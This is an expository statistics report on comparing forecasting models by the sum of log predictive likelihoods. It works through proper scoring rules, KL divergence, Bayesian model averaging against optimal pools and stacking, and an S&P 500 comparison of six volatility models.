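# Comparing forecasting models by the sum of log predictive likelihoods

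## What the sum of log predictive likelihoods measures

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to every range of values that a future quantity might take. For inflation, it gives a curve that is higher over more likely values, rather than a single figure such as 2.1 per cent. Forecasters in economics, finance, meteorology and epidemiology now routinely produce such curves, and different models often give different curves for the same quantity. A scoring rule converts each curve and the value that later occurred into one number, so that researchers can compare the models' past forecasts.

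The logarithmic rule, proposed by I. J. Good in 1952, is one of the oldest scoring rules and has been widely used since, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A forecast's score is the natural logarithm of the height of its density curve at the value that occurred. Adding these logarithms over many forecasts gives one total per model, and the model with the highest total is usually preferred. Machine-learning researchers call the average of these logarithms the test log-likelihood. Meteorologists reverse the sign and call the score ignorance, so lower is better. This report does not reverse the sign, so higher is better throughout.

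### From one forecast to a sum

A model's *predictive density* is a curve that gives the probability density the model assigns to each possible future value, using only data available when the forecast is made. Density is probability per unit of the outcome. If the density at 2.0 is 0.4, the chance of an outcome between 1.95 and 2.05 is about 0.4 times 0.1, or 4 per cent.

A statistical model usually has unknown parameters, and there are two common ways to produce a predictive density from it. One is to estimate the parameters and treat the estimates as exact. The other is the Bayesian method, which starts with a prior distribution over the parameters, updates it with the data, and averages the predictive density over the updated distribution. This averaging usually makes the density somewhat wider. Both kinds of density are scored in the same way. In *Optimal Prediction Pools*, Geweke and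 Amisano (2009) even allow a density based entirely on someone's judgement, provided that it is mathematically complete and uses no information from after the forecast date.

The *predictive likelihood* is the predictive density evaluated at the value that occurred. Its natural log is the *log score*, and the unit of a log score is the *nat*. The *log predictive score* of a model A is the sum of its log scores over the evaluation sample:

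LS(A) = ln p(y₁ | A) + ln p(y₂ | A) + … + ln p(y_T | A)

Here y₁ to y_T are the values that occurred, and each density uses only the data available when its forecast was made. Dividing the sum by the number of forecasts T gives the *mean log score*. Adding the logs of the densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so if one model's sum is one nat higher than another's, it gave the whole sequence of outcomes e (about 2.7) times as much density.

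The *forecast horizon* and the *variable set* determine which densities enter the sum. The horizon, h, is the number of periods between the date a forecast is made and the date it is for. The variable set is the list of series whose joint predictive density is scored. A joint score also depends on how the series move together, so it generally differs from the total of the single-series scores. Two sums are comparable only if they cover the same outcomes at the same horizon. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores from different sets of situations confuses the forecaster's skill with the predictability of what is being forecast, which for weather varies a good deal by place and season.

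### Held-out data and forecasts made in sequence

The sum must include only outcomes that the model had not been fitted to when it predicted them. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, explain that a fitted model will on average predict new data less accurately than the data used to fit it, even when the model family contains the true process. This is because fitting adjusts the parameters partly to noise in the sample, and a larger model can fit more of that noise. Scores on the fitting data therefore overstate how accurately every model predicts new data, especially larger models.

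A researcher can separate the data used for fitting from the data used for scoring in two ways, which suit different problems. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the researcher can fit the model once on a random part of them and score it on the rest. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh et al., 2024) defines the test log-likelihood in this setting.

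For a time series, a random split breaks the definition of a predictive density. A model that predicts March after training on February and April is interpolating, which is much easier than forecasting. The researcher instead moves through the sample in order. At each date, the model uses the data up to that date to produce a density for a later value, and the researcher scores the density once that value is known. *Comparing Density Forecast Models* (Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu, 2007) lists three ways to estimate the model's parameters. A recursive scheme uses every observation so far, a rolling scheme uses only the most recent R observations, and a fixed scheme estimates the parameters once, on the first R observations. The recursive scheme has the advantage of more data, but the paper uses the rolling scheme for its own study of stock returns because that scheme may cope better with parameters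 that shift over time.

For forecasts one period ahead, the sum of the log scores is the log of the joint density that the model assigned to the entire evaluation sample, because the joint density of a series equals the density of its first value, times the density of the second given the first, and so on. If a Bayesian model is scored from the first observation, the sum is the log of its *marginal likelihood*, the density of the whole sample after averaging over the prior. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor* between them.

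### Three outcomes scored under two models

N(m, v) denotes a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Suppose one model always forecasts N(0,1) and another always forecasts N(0,4), which has twice the standard deviation. The outcomes are 0.2, −0.5 and 3.0.

| Outcome | Density under N(0,1) | Log score | Density under N(0,4) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.391 | −0.94 | 0.198 | −1.62 |
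| −0.5 | 0.352 | −1.04 | 0.193 | −1.64 |
| 3.0 | 0.004 | −5.42 | 0.065 | −2.74 |
| Sum | | −7.40 | | −6.00 |

The wider model wins by 1.40 nats, which means that it gave the three outcomes together about four times as much density. It lost on the first two, and without the third the narrow model would have won by 1.28 nats. On ordinary outcomes the narrow curve is roughly twice as high as the wide one, and it is never more than twice as high, so the narrow model's lead cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per forecast. At the third outcome, 3.0, the wide curve is almost fifteen times as high, so the wide model leads by 2.68 nats on that forecast. The two curves cross at 1.36 on either side of zero, and beyond that the wide model's advantage grows with the square of the outcome.

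Three observations are too few to show whether the 3.0 was an unlucky draw or a sign that the narrow model is wrong. Even if the data really came from N(0,1), the wide model would have the higher sum in about 14 per cent of samples of three and about 5 per cent of samples of ten.

### The link to Kullback-Leibler divergence

Over many forecasts the luck averages out, and what remains has a precise meaning. Let p be the true density of the outcome and q the density that a model forecasts. The expected log score of q is the average of ln q(y) when y comes from p. Adding and subtracting ln p(y) inside the average splits it in two:

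∫ p(y) ln q(y) dy = ∫ p(y) ln p(y) dy − ∫ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) ) dy

The first integral on the right is the expected log score of a forecaster who knows the true distribution p. It does not contain q and depends only on how spread out p is. The second integral is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from p to q, which is the expected loss in log score from forecasting with q instead of p. The expected log score of q is therefore a constant minus the KL divergence.

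The divergence is never negative. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1. Substituting x = q(y)/p(y) and averaging over p shows that the expected value of ln(q/p) is at most the integral of q, minus one, which is at most zero because q is a density and integrates to one. So no forecast has a higher expected log score than the true density, and only a forecast that agrees with the true density can equal it.

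In practice nobody knows p, and hence nobody can compute either integral on the right. A comparison does not need them. For two forecasts q₁ and q₂, subtracting one expected score from the other removes the constant:

expected score of q₁ − expected score of q₂ = KL(p, q₂) − KL(p, q₁)

Bao and colleagues base their test on this cancellation. The model with the higher expected log score is closer to the true process in KL divergence, even when every candidate is a *misspecified model*, one that does not match the true process at any parameter values. In economics and finance, all the candidates are usually misspecified.

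"Closer" here means a smaller KL divergence from the truth to the forecast; measuring from the forecast to the truth can give a different number. Betancourt (2015) explains in *A Unified Treatment of Predictive Model Comparison* why the average must be taken over the truth. An average over the forecast would cover only regions where the forecast places probability, so a model that ignored half of the possible outcomes could still look good. An average over the truth includes the outcomes the model ignored. If outcomes can fall where a model assigns zero density, the divergence is infinite, and in a finite sample one such outcome makes the model's sum minus infinity, whatever its other scores. Some forecasting contests have set a minimum score for this reason.

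A law of large numbers connects expected scores to the scores on an actual sample. If the test data are independent draws from a single distribution and the expected score is finite, the mean log score converges to its expectation as the test set grows. Deshpande and colleagues point out that this holds even if the model is wrong, because the independence assumption concerns only the data. Observations in a time series depend on one another, so Geweke and Amisano instead assume that the true process is ergodic, which roughly means that averages over one long history converge to the same values as averages over many separate histories. The true density at each date depends on what has already happened, so the mean score difference converges to a difference in average KL divergence, taken over the conditions that the series typically passes through. If the economy changes permanently halfway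 through the sample, the mean score still measures how well the model forecast that sample, but it need not indicate how well the model will forecast the next ten years.

With a finite number of forecasts, the mean log score is an estimate with a margin of error. For independent test data, Deshpande and colleagues put a 95 per cent interval around each model's mean, two standard errors either way, and declare a winner only when the intervals do not overlap. This is cautious because the models face the same outcomes, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. For the two normal models above, with N(0,1) as the truth, the narrow model leads by 0.32 nats per forecast on average. It would typically take about 31 forecasts for the separate intervals to stop overlapping, but only about 12 for an interval around the mean forecast-by-forecast difference to exclude zero.

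When a model has parameters to estimate, Bao and colleagues divide the shortfall that the score measures into the gap between the truth and the model at its best possible parameter values, and the further loss from having only estimates of those values. If the truth is normal with variance 1 and the forecaster knows everything except the mean, using the average of R past observations as the forecast mean lowers the expected score by 1/(2R) nats per forecast. This loss is 0.025 nats with twenty observations and 0.005 with a hundred, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. When data are limited, a large model may thus have a lower expected score than a crude one, even if it could come closer to the truth with unlimited data. The sum therefore depends on the combination of model, estimation method and sample size, and changing any of them can alter the ranking.

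### What different errors cost

When truth and forecast are both normal, the KL divergence has a simple formula. With truth N(0,1) and a forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the cost per forecast in nats is

ln s + (1 + m²) / (2s²) − 1/2

| Forecast | Expected log score | Cost per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: mean 0, standard deviation 1 | −1.42 | 0 |
| Standard deviation halved to 0.5 | −2.23 | 0.81 |
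| Standard deviation doubled to 2 | −1.74 | 0.32 |
| Mean wrong by 1, standard deviation 1 | −1.92 | 0.50 |
| Mean wrong by 1, standard deviation 0.5 | −4.23 | 2.81 |
| Mean wrong by 1, standard deviation 1.41 | −1.77 | 0.35 |

If outcomes are normal and the forecast is normal with the correct mean, a forecast with half the true standard deviation loses about two and a half times as much expected log score as one with double. Compared with the true distribution, the narrower forecast gains at most 0.69 nats, when the outcome falls near the centre, and loses at least 5.3 nats when the outcome lands two or more true standard deviations from the mean, which happens about once in twenty-two draws. If s is the ratio of the forecast standard deviation to the true one, the expected loss grows like 1/(2s²) as s shrinks towards zero, but only like log s as s grows. A forecast that is ten times too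 wide therefore loses less than two nats per outcome on average.

The penalty for a biased mean depends on the forecast's stated width. A bias of one standard deviation lowers the expected log score by 0.50 nats if the width is right. If the forecast is half as wide as it should be, the same bias lowers the score by 2.00 nats, on top of the loss from the narrowness itself. A forecaster who cannot remove the bias does best to widen the forecast until its variance equals the true variance plus the squared bias, which reduces the loss to 0.35 nats (last row of the table). A model with a worse central forecast can therefore get a higher log score if its stated uncertainty better matches the size of its errors.

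Small errors barely change the sum. A standard deviation that is 10 per cent too small lowers the expected sum by 0.012 nats per forecast, or about one nat over a hundred forecasts. Large differences between sums usually come from predictive distributions that are far too wide or too narrow, from a run of biased forecasts, or from a few outcomes far out in the tail of one model's distribution.

### Proper and local scores

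Adding up the predictive likelihoods without taking logarithms can reward forecasters for reporting a density they know to be false, as Gneiting and Raftery show. Suppose again that the true distribution is N(0,1). A forecaster who reports exactly that has an expected likelihood of 0.28. One who reports a uniform density between −0.5 and 0.5 has a higher expected likelihood, 0.38, although 62 per cent of outcomes fall outside that range. Under the log score, the uniform forecast has an expected score of minus infinity because it assigns zero density to those outcomes.

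A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is highest when forecasters report what they believe, and a strictly proper rule has its maximum only there. The earlier argument from ln x ≤ x − 1 shows that the log score is strictly proper, because p can also stand for a forecaster's belief. Propriety matters even when no person is making the forecasts, because researchers also use scores to choose and tune models, and an improper rule would lead them to favour curves that are systematically too sharp.

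Many other scoring rules are also proper, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews several large families of them. Given enough data, they all rank the true distribution first. But two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasts in opposite orders even with unlimited data, so choosing the log score also involves a judgment about which errors matter most.

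The log score is essentially the only proper scoring rule that is local, meaning that it depends on the forecast only through the density at the value that occurred. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, proved for continuous outcomes that, under regularity conditions, every proper local rule has the form a·ln p(y) + f(y), where a is a nonnegative constant and f depends only on the outcome. Geweke and Amisano trace the same result for discrete outcomes to work in the 1960s.

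If the score is a smooth function g of the reported density at the outcome, a forecaster with belief p chooses the report q that maximises the average of g(q(y)) over p, subject to q integrating to one. At the best choice, p(y) times the slope g′(q(y)) must equal the same constant at every y, since otherwise moving a little density from one place to another would raise the average. Propriety requires the solution to be q = p, so p·g′(p) must be constant whatever value p takes. The slope of g at u is then a constant divided by u, so g must be a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. If g may also vary with the outcome itself, the added constant becomes the function f(y).

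The theorem needs at least three possible outcomes. With only two, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so every rule is trivially local, including the Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability of an event and its result, 1 or 0), which is also proper. The theorem also requires the score to depend only on the probability or density that the forecast gives to the actual outcome. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, let the score also depend on the slope and higher derivatives of the density at the outcome, and they find a large class of further proper rules.

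Bernardo's argument for local scores, as Gneiting and Raftery quote it, is that a judge of a scientist's final conclusions should look only at the probability given to a small interval around the true value. Probability placed on other outcomes matters only because it leaves less for the one that occurred. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, adds a case against a popular alternative, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole cumulative forecast distribution with a step at the outcome. A given forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome falls on the forecast's median. If the forecast has two humps, one on each side of zero, and no probability in between, it gets its best CRPS when the outcome is zero. Du shows that the CRPS can in this way give a better score to a forecast that gave the outcome no density than to one that gave it a lot.

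The objection to locality is that the score does not reward a forecast for putting probability near the outcome. Suppose inflation is 2.0 per cent and two forecasts both had a density of 0.05 at that value. One had put most of its probability between 2.2 and 2.8, the other between 7 and 9. Their log scores are identical, although most users would consider the first forecast much better. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have argued for distance-sensitive scoring rules for this reason, and themselves regard Bernardo's premise as open to debate. They find sensitivity to distance most desirable when predictive distributions tend to have several peaks.

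A second complaint, which goes back to Selten (1998) and is cited in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), is that the log score is unbounded and reacts strongly to small changes in the forecast. Lowering a density from 0.001 to 0.0001 is invisible on a plot of the curve, but it lowers the score by 2.30 nats if the outcome lands there. Locality does not determine whether this sensitivity is desirable. Someone who insures against rare disasters needs the score to pick up that tenfold difference, while for someone who cares about typical quarters it is mostly noise from a part of the curve that the modeller may never have thought about.

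Ehm and Gneiting, in *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011), report that local and non-local proper rules generally gave comparable results on their meteorological data and in their other experience. The rules are likely to agree when the predictive densities are smooth and have a single peak, because a density that puts a lot of probability near the outcome will then normally be high at the outcome too. The near-miss example depended on a sharp drop in density just beside the value that occurred.

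### Units and the level of the score

A log score is hard to interpret on its own because its level depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the three outcomes above are percentages, and someone rewrites them as the fractions 0.002, −0.005 and 0.03. Every curve becomes a hundred times narrower and a hundred times higher, because the area under it must stay at one. Each log score rises by ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The two sums go from −7.40 and −6.00 to 6.41 and 7.82, although neither forecast has improved. The wider model still leads by 1.40.

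The same cancellation holds for any smooth one-to-one change of variable, such as taking the log of a price. The change multiplies each model's density at the outcome by a factor that depends on the outcome but not on the model, so every model's log score shifts by the same amount. Du shows that the non-local proper rules in that study can rank two forecasts differently after the variable is transformed.

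The level also depends on how hard the series is to predict. A perfect forecast of a normal variable with standard deviation 1 has an expected log score of −1.42. If the standard deviation is 5, a perfect forecast has an expected log score of −3.03, which is lower than the −2.23 of the badly overconfident forecast in the table. A positive log score means only that the density at the outcome was above one, and a negative score does not necessarily mean that the forecast was bad. Betancourt similarly notes that the difference between two divergences is meaningful, but that there is no canonical threshold below which the divergence makes a model valid.

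The differences keep that meaning only if all the models express their densities for the same kind of outcome. If a model uses a continuous curve to forecast data that can take only certain values, such as figures rounded to one decimal place, it can raise its score without limit by putting very thin, very tall spikes on those values. The spikes don't improve its forecast of which value will occur. Gneiting and Raftery recount that this problem emerged in a forecasting competition at a workshop in Southampton in April 2005. The problem disappears if every model assigns probabilities to the rounded values, because a probability, unlike a density, cannot exceed one.

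## Two wrong models of a known distribution

In *Prediction with Misspecified Models* (2012), Geweke and Amisano construct an example in which outcomes are independent draws from a known, fixed distribution, which makes it possible to calculate each model's KL divergence. Each of the two models, A₁ and A₂, forecasts with its own fixed density, which it does not update using the data, so there is no estimation error.

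A₁ predicts well most of the time, but it gives a probability below 0.001 to outcomes of 3 or less, which occur about 5 per cent of the time. A₂ puts a quarter of its probability on outcomes that occur less than once in a thousand draws.

| Forecast | Expected log predictive score, 100 observations | Mean log score | KL divergence per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | −225.3 | −2.253 | 0 |
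| A₁ | −269.1 | −2.691 | 0.438 |
| A₂ | −307.5 | −3.075 | 0.822 |

The errors just described account for at least a third of each divergence. Sorting the outcomes into two groups cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the group probabilities is a lower bound. For A₁ this is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.001) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.999), or 0.15 nats. The same calculation for A₂ gives 0.28 nats.

A₁ leads by 0.384 nats per observation on average, or 3.8 nats after ten observations and 38.4 after a hundred. The random variation in this lead grows only with the square root of the number of observations, so the chance that A₂ has the higher sum shrinks towards zero. More data therefore make the ranking more certain, but they do not improve A₁, whose expected shortfall from the truth grows from 4.4 nats after ten observations to 43.8 after a hundred. This shortfall cannot be inferred from the two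 sums alone, because a perfect forecast of a normal variable with a standard deviation of 3.57 would have the same expected log score per observation as A₁, −2.691.

### Why Bayesian model averaging discards A₂

Bayesian model averaging combines the models' predictive densities, weighting each model by its posterior probability. If A₁ and A₂ start with equal probabilities, the weight on A₂ is

p(data | A₂) / [ p(data | A₁) + p(data | A₂) ]

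At the expected scores for 100 observations, this weight is 1.92 × 10⁻¹⁷, and A₁ has all the remaining weight even though it is also wrong.

The result follows from the denominator, which has one term for each candidate and none for the possibility that both are false. The two probabilities must therefore add up to one however badly both models forecast. The formula uses only the ratio of the two likelihoods. If the true density were added as a third candidate, the weight on A₁ would fall from almost one to about 1 in 10¹⁹.

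Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls the method "soft model selection". It spreads weight over several models only while there are too few data to tell which one generated them all. In Minka's example, three overlapping circles are each used as a rule for classifying points, and a point's true class depends on whether it lies inside at least two of them. An equal vote of the three rules is always right. Bayesian model averaging puts more and more weight on the single circle with the lowest error rate, so its accuracy falls as the training set grows. With enough data, a circle with an error rate of 19.99 per cent would get all the weight even if the others had error rates of 20 per cent.

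Bayesian model averaging cannot achieve a higher log predictive score than the better of the two models. If a forecaster starts with equal weights and updates them after every outcome, the product of the successive predictive likelihoods equals the average of the two models' densities for the whole sample. This average is at most the larger density and at least half of it, so the log predictive score of the averaged forecast is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, below that of the better model.

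### Models with parameters to estimate

A₁ and A₂ are fixed curves, but most models have parameters. As data accumulate, the estimates in a misspecified model usually converge to the values that bring the model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, which econometricians call the pseudo-true values. For a normal distribution with a free mean and variance, these are the mean and variance of the true distribution, whatever its shape. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the results that establish this limit for Bayesian posteriors, which go back to Berk (1966).

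In a long sample, the log predictive score therefore compares the models at their pseudo-true values. The posterior narrows around those values just as it would around true ones, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the model is good. Jewson adds that posterior intervals no longer have their stated coverage in repeated samples, and that removing one outlier or slightly changing the model's tails can move the pseudo-true values a long way. They are this sensitive because the log score is unbounded. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) also allows for every candidate being wrong, but compares them with a broader family of proper scoring rules.

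The false certainty of posterior probabilities also arises in applied economics. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) re-examined nine versions of a well-known dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a macroeconomic model derived from assumptions about how households and firms behave. On the original data, one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. When the data were resampled in blocks 1,000 times, some version exceeded 0.99 in 35 per cent of the resamples, and five different versions did so at least once.

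For linear regressions with a known error variance, Oelrich and colleagues derive how much the log Bayes factor varies from sample to sample. The variance rises with the distance between the two models' best predictions and with the number of parameters the models do not share, and it is larger when the models understate the noise in the data. The models' distance from the truth does not directly affect the variance, but very poor models can be further apart from each other. Comparing a few very different models is therefore likely to produce overconfident probabilities.

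### Linear pools

A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the models' predictive densities, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Bayesian model averaging also produces a linear pool at each date, but it uses the models' posterior probabilities as weights. An optimal pool uses the weights that maximise the pool's log predictive score. Hall and Mitchell proposed this choice in 2007, and in the long run it minimises the KL divergence from the truth to the pool.

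Let aₜ and bₜ be the predictive likelihoods of A₁ and A₂ at date t, and let w be the weight on A₁. The pool's sum and its first two derivatives are

f(w) = Σ ln[ w·aₜ + (1 − w)·bₜ ]

f′(w) = Σ (aₜ − bₜ) / [ w·aₜ + (1 − w)·bₜ ]

f″(w) = −Σ { (aₜ − bₜ) / [ w·aₜ + (1 − w)·bₜ ] }²

The second derivative is minus a sum of squares, so it is negative unless the models give the same density to every outcome. The sum is therefore a concave function of the weight, with a single peak that a computer can find by moving uphill from any starting point. The sum is still concave with more models, because the pool's density is linear in the weights, the log of a linear function is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave.

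The slope at w = 1 determines whether A₂ belongs in the pool. Moving some weight from A₁ to A₂ raises the sum if f′(1) is negative, which happens when the average of bₜ/aₜ is above one. A few outcomes can push the average that high. If A₂ gives one outcome a thousand times as much density as A₁, that outcome alone lifts the average above one in any sample of fewer than a thousand, even if A₂ forecasts much worse on all the others.

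In the constructed example, the best long-run weights are 0.908 on A₁ and 0.092 on A₂. The expected score of this pool over 100 observations is −230.3, which is 5.0 nats below that of the true distribution, whereas A₁ alone is 43.8 below. The pool's density is never less than 0.908 times that of A₁, so including A₂ lowers the score by at most 0.097 nats on any outcome. The benefit comes from outcomes to which A₁ assigns almost no probability. If it comes entirely from the 5 per cent of outcomes at 3 or below, the pool must outscore A₁ by an average of about eight nats or more on each.

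A₂ contributes because its errors differ from those of A₁, and its rank matters little. Models with negligible posterior probability also keep substantial weight in Geweke and Amisano's pools of stock-return models and of macroeconomic models.

### Two equally wrong models of a switching mean

In *Optimal Prediction Pools*, Geweke and Amisano give an example in which pooling helps much less. The true process has a variance of 1 and a mean of 1 if the previous outcome was positive and −1 if it was negative. Both models treat the observations as independent draws from a normal distribution, but A₁ requires a mean of at least 1 and A₂ a mean of at most −1. The pseudo-true mean is 1 in A₁ and −1 in A₂. The pseudo-true variance is 3 in both models because each distribution must be wide enough to cover the outcomes around the other mean.

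| Forecast | Expected log score | Shortfall from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Either model alone | −1.968 | 0.549 |
| Best pool (equal weights) | −1.866 | 0.447 |
| Mixture model | −1.756 | 0.337 |
| The truth | −1.419 | 0 |

Geweke and Amisano obtained −1.974 for the single models by simulation, and the table shows the exact value.

A mixture model has the same algebraic form as a pool, but it estimates the weight and the parameters of both components together. Here each component of the mixture can have a variance of only 1, because the other component covers the remaining outcomes. The pool has to use the curves as they are, each with a variance of 3, and averaging two curves with different means raises the pool's variance to 4. The long-run variance of the outcomes is only 2. A single normal curve with mean 0 and variance 2, which the restrictions on the means rule out, would score −1.766,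 higher than the pool. No model that ignores the previous outcome can gain the last 0.337 nats.

The posterior probabilities of A₁ and A₂ need not be near one half, even though both models are equally far from the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains that when two distributions are equally bad, there is a real chance that the posterior all but excludes one of them. In the switching example, with both curves fixed at their pseudo-true values, the log Bayes factor is two-thirds of the sum of the outcomes. Over 100 observations, it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 20 nats, so one of the two models would get a posterior probability above 99 per cent in roughly four samples out of five.

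Egidi and Ntzoufras (2026), in *Stochastic Bayes factors*, propose a check that can expose such cases. The researcher simulates new data sets from each model, computes the Bayes factor on each data set, and sees whether the observed value is typical of either model. If A₁ were true here, the log Bayes factor after 100 observations would average 67 nats, with a standard deviation of about 12. An observed value of 20 would make A₁ seem practically certain by the usual calculation, but it is about four standard deviations below the average expected under A₁ and even further from what A₂ would produce.

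### The highest sum and no weight

When there are only two models, the one with the higher sum always has positive weight in the best pool. With three it can drop out. Geweke and Amisano show this with two observations and the following predictive likelihoods:

| | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Observation 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Log predictive score | −1.83 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

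A₁ has the highest sum of any single model, and with equal prior probabilities it would also have the highest posterior probability, 44 per cent. But an equally weighted pool of A₂ and A₃ has a density of 0.55 at both observations, for a sum of −1.20. Shifting any weight to A₁ replaces part of that 0.55 with 0.4, so the best weight on A₁ is zero. If either A₂ or A₃ is removed, the best weight on A₁ is two-thirds.

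A model's weight in a pool thus depends on which other models are in it, and a model can get zero weight without being bad. However, Geweke and Amisano prove that if a model gets zero weight in every two-model pool with another candidate, it also gets zero weight in the pool of all the candidates. A₁ is still the right choice from this table by the log score if only one forecast will be used. The sum ranks forecasts for use on their own, which is a different task from choosing models to combine.

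### Evidence that every candidate is false

If A₁ were the true density, no pool could have a higher expected log score. Geweke and Amisano conclude that if a long-run pool puts positive weight on several different models, none of them is true. Two models that do not contain one another but have the same long-run mean score must also both be false, since only the true density attains the maximum.

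In a finite sample, the pool's lead must be large enough to rule out luck. If A₁ is true, the ratio of the pool's density to A₁'s density has an expected value of one, because averaging the ratio over A₁ integrates the pool's density, which gives one. The product of the ratios over the whole sample also has an expected value of one, provided that the weights at each date use only earlier data. A nonnegative quantity with an expected value of one exceeds eᶜ with probability at most e⁻ᶜ, so a lead of five nats over A₁ would occur in at most 0.7 per cent of samples if A₁ were true. If the pool leads every member by that much, the same bound applies to each.

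The condition on the weights is needed because a researcher who chooses them after seeing the whole sample can always match the best member by giving it a weight of one, so the pool will usually score slightly higher even if that member is true. The argument also concerns complete predictive densities, so a model of the right form with badly estimated parameters can score lower than a pool.

The pool's lead over its best member is also a lower bound on how far that member falls short of the truth. The bound is 0.388 nats per observation in the first example, 89 per cent of the actual gap, and 0.102 nats in the switching example, only 19 per cent of the gap. It can be zero even when the best member is wrong, so a pool's failure to beat its best member is no evidence that this member is true. For example, if the truth is N(0,1) and the candidates are N(0,4) and N(0,9), the best pool puts all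 its weight on N(0,4), which is still 0.32 nats per forecast short of the truth.

### Estimating the weights

Statisticians call a problem *M-open* when no candidate is true and nobody can write down the true model. For such problems, *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) recommends stacking, which chooses pool weights by their log score on observations left out of the fitting. The paper tests stacking on draws from N(3.4, 1) with eight candidates, N(1,1) to N(8,1). Bayesian model averaging converges to N(3,1), while stacking keeps a combination and has a higher expected log score except in extremely small samples. Adding more copies of N(4,1) shifts the Bayesian weights towards that model and worsens the Bayesian forecast, but leaves the stacked forecast essentially unchanged.

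Two papers trace the difference between the two methods to where the logarithm is taken. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, notes that weights proportional to exponentiated scores, which include Bayesian posterior probabilities, maximise a weighted average of the models' separate log scores, minus a penalty. As the sample grows, the penalty becomes negligible and all the weight goes to the model with the highest log score. Stacking maximises the log of the averaged density, which can favour a combination at any sample size. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, also take the log after averaging, but they average over parameter values within a single model. Their distribution over those values concentrates on one value if the model is correct, and otherwise settles on the combination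 that forecasts best.

A disadvantage of freely chosen weights is that the researcher must estimate them. Vassend compared several methods on twelve classification data sets. On the smallest, with 65 observations, exponentiated weights had a mean log score of −0.272 and stacking −0.287. On the largest, with 30,161 observations, stacking did better, scoring −0.321 against −0.345. Vassend's own method chooses weights by the pool's fit but penalises models that score much better on their fitting data than on new data. It had the best score on nine of the twelve sets, although its average lead over stacking was only 0.004 nats. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) accounts for uncertainty in the weights by estimating a probability distribution over them.

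A pool can also make almost no difference to the forecasts. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, had a language model write 250 candidate statistical programs for each of three tasks, predicting US counties' losses from wildfires, floods and hurricanes. Bayesian model averaging put a weight of at least 0.998 on one program in every task, while stacking divided the weight between two or three. Bayesian model averaging and stacking had held-out log scores of −177.922 and −177.897 for wildfires, −5.983 and −5.999 for hurricanes, and −370.340 each for floods. With only 20 counties for fitting and ten for testing in each task, these differences are too small to show which method is better. The identical flood scores suggest that the two programs in the stacked pool made nearly the same forecasts, in which case dividing the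 weight between them could not have helped.

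## Six models of daily S&P 500 returns

In *Optimal Prediction Pools*, Geweke and Amisano compare six models of daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. The outcome is the log return in per cent, which is 100 times the log of the ratio of the day's closing price to the previous day's. For every trading day from 15 December 1976 to 16 December 2005, each model uses the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years of data, to produce a density for that day's return. This gives 7,324 one-day-ahead forecasts per model, far more than in the constructed examples.

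The average daily return is close to zero, so the models differ mainly in how they describe volatility (the standard deviation of returns) and the tails of the distribution. Volatility varies over time, and large moves in either direction tend to follow other large moves.

- The Gaussian model treats all returns as independent draws from one normal distribution.
- GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity) uses a normal distribution whose variance changes daily. The variance is a constant, plus a multiple of the previous day's squared surprise, plus a multiple of the previous day's variance.
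- EGARCH (exponential GARCH) models the log of the variance and allows a fall in prices to raise volatility more than an equal rise does.
- t-GARCH has the same variance equation as GARCH, but its shocks follow a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal.
- In the stochastic volatility model, the log of the variance follows a random path of its own, which the forecaster must infer from the returns.
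- In the hierarchical Markov normal mixture ("the mixture" below), the market moves at random among five hidden states that can persist for some time, and each state has its own mixture of five normal distributions.

Geweke and Amisano plug maximum likelihood estimates into the Gaussian, GARCH and EGARCH models. For the other three they use the Bayesian method.

| Model | Log predictive score | Nats behind t-GARCH | Nats behind per day | Extra density from t-GARCH per day |
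|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-GARCH | −9,317.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | −9,336.60 | 19 | 0.0026 | 0.3% |
| Stochastic volatility | −9,460.93 | 143 | 0.0196 | 2.0% |
| EGARCH | −9,549.41 | 232 | 0.0317 | 3.2% |
| GARCH | −9,574.41 | 257 | 0.0351 | 3.6% |
| Gaussian | −10,570.80 | 1,253 | 0.1711 | 18.7% |

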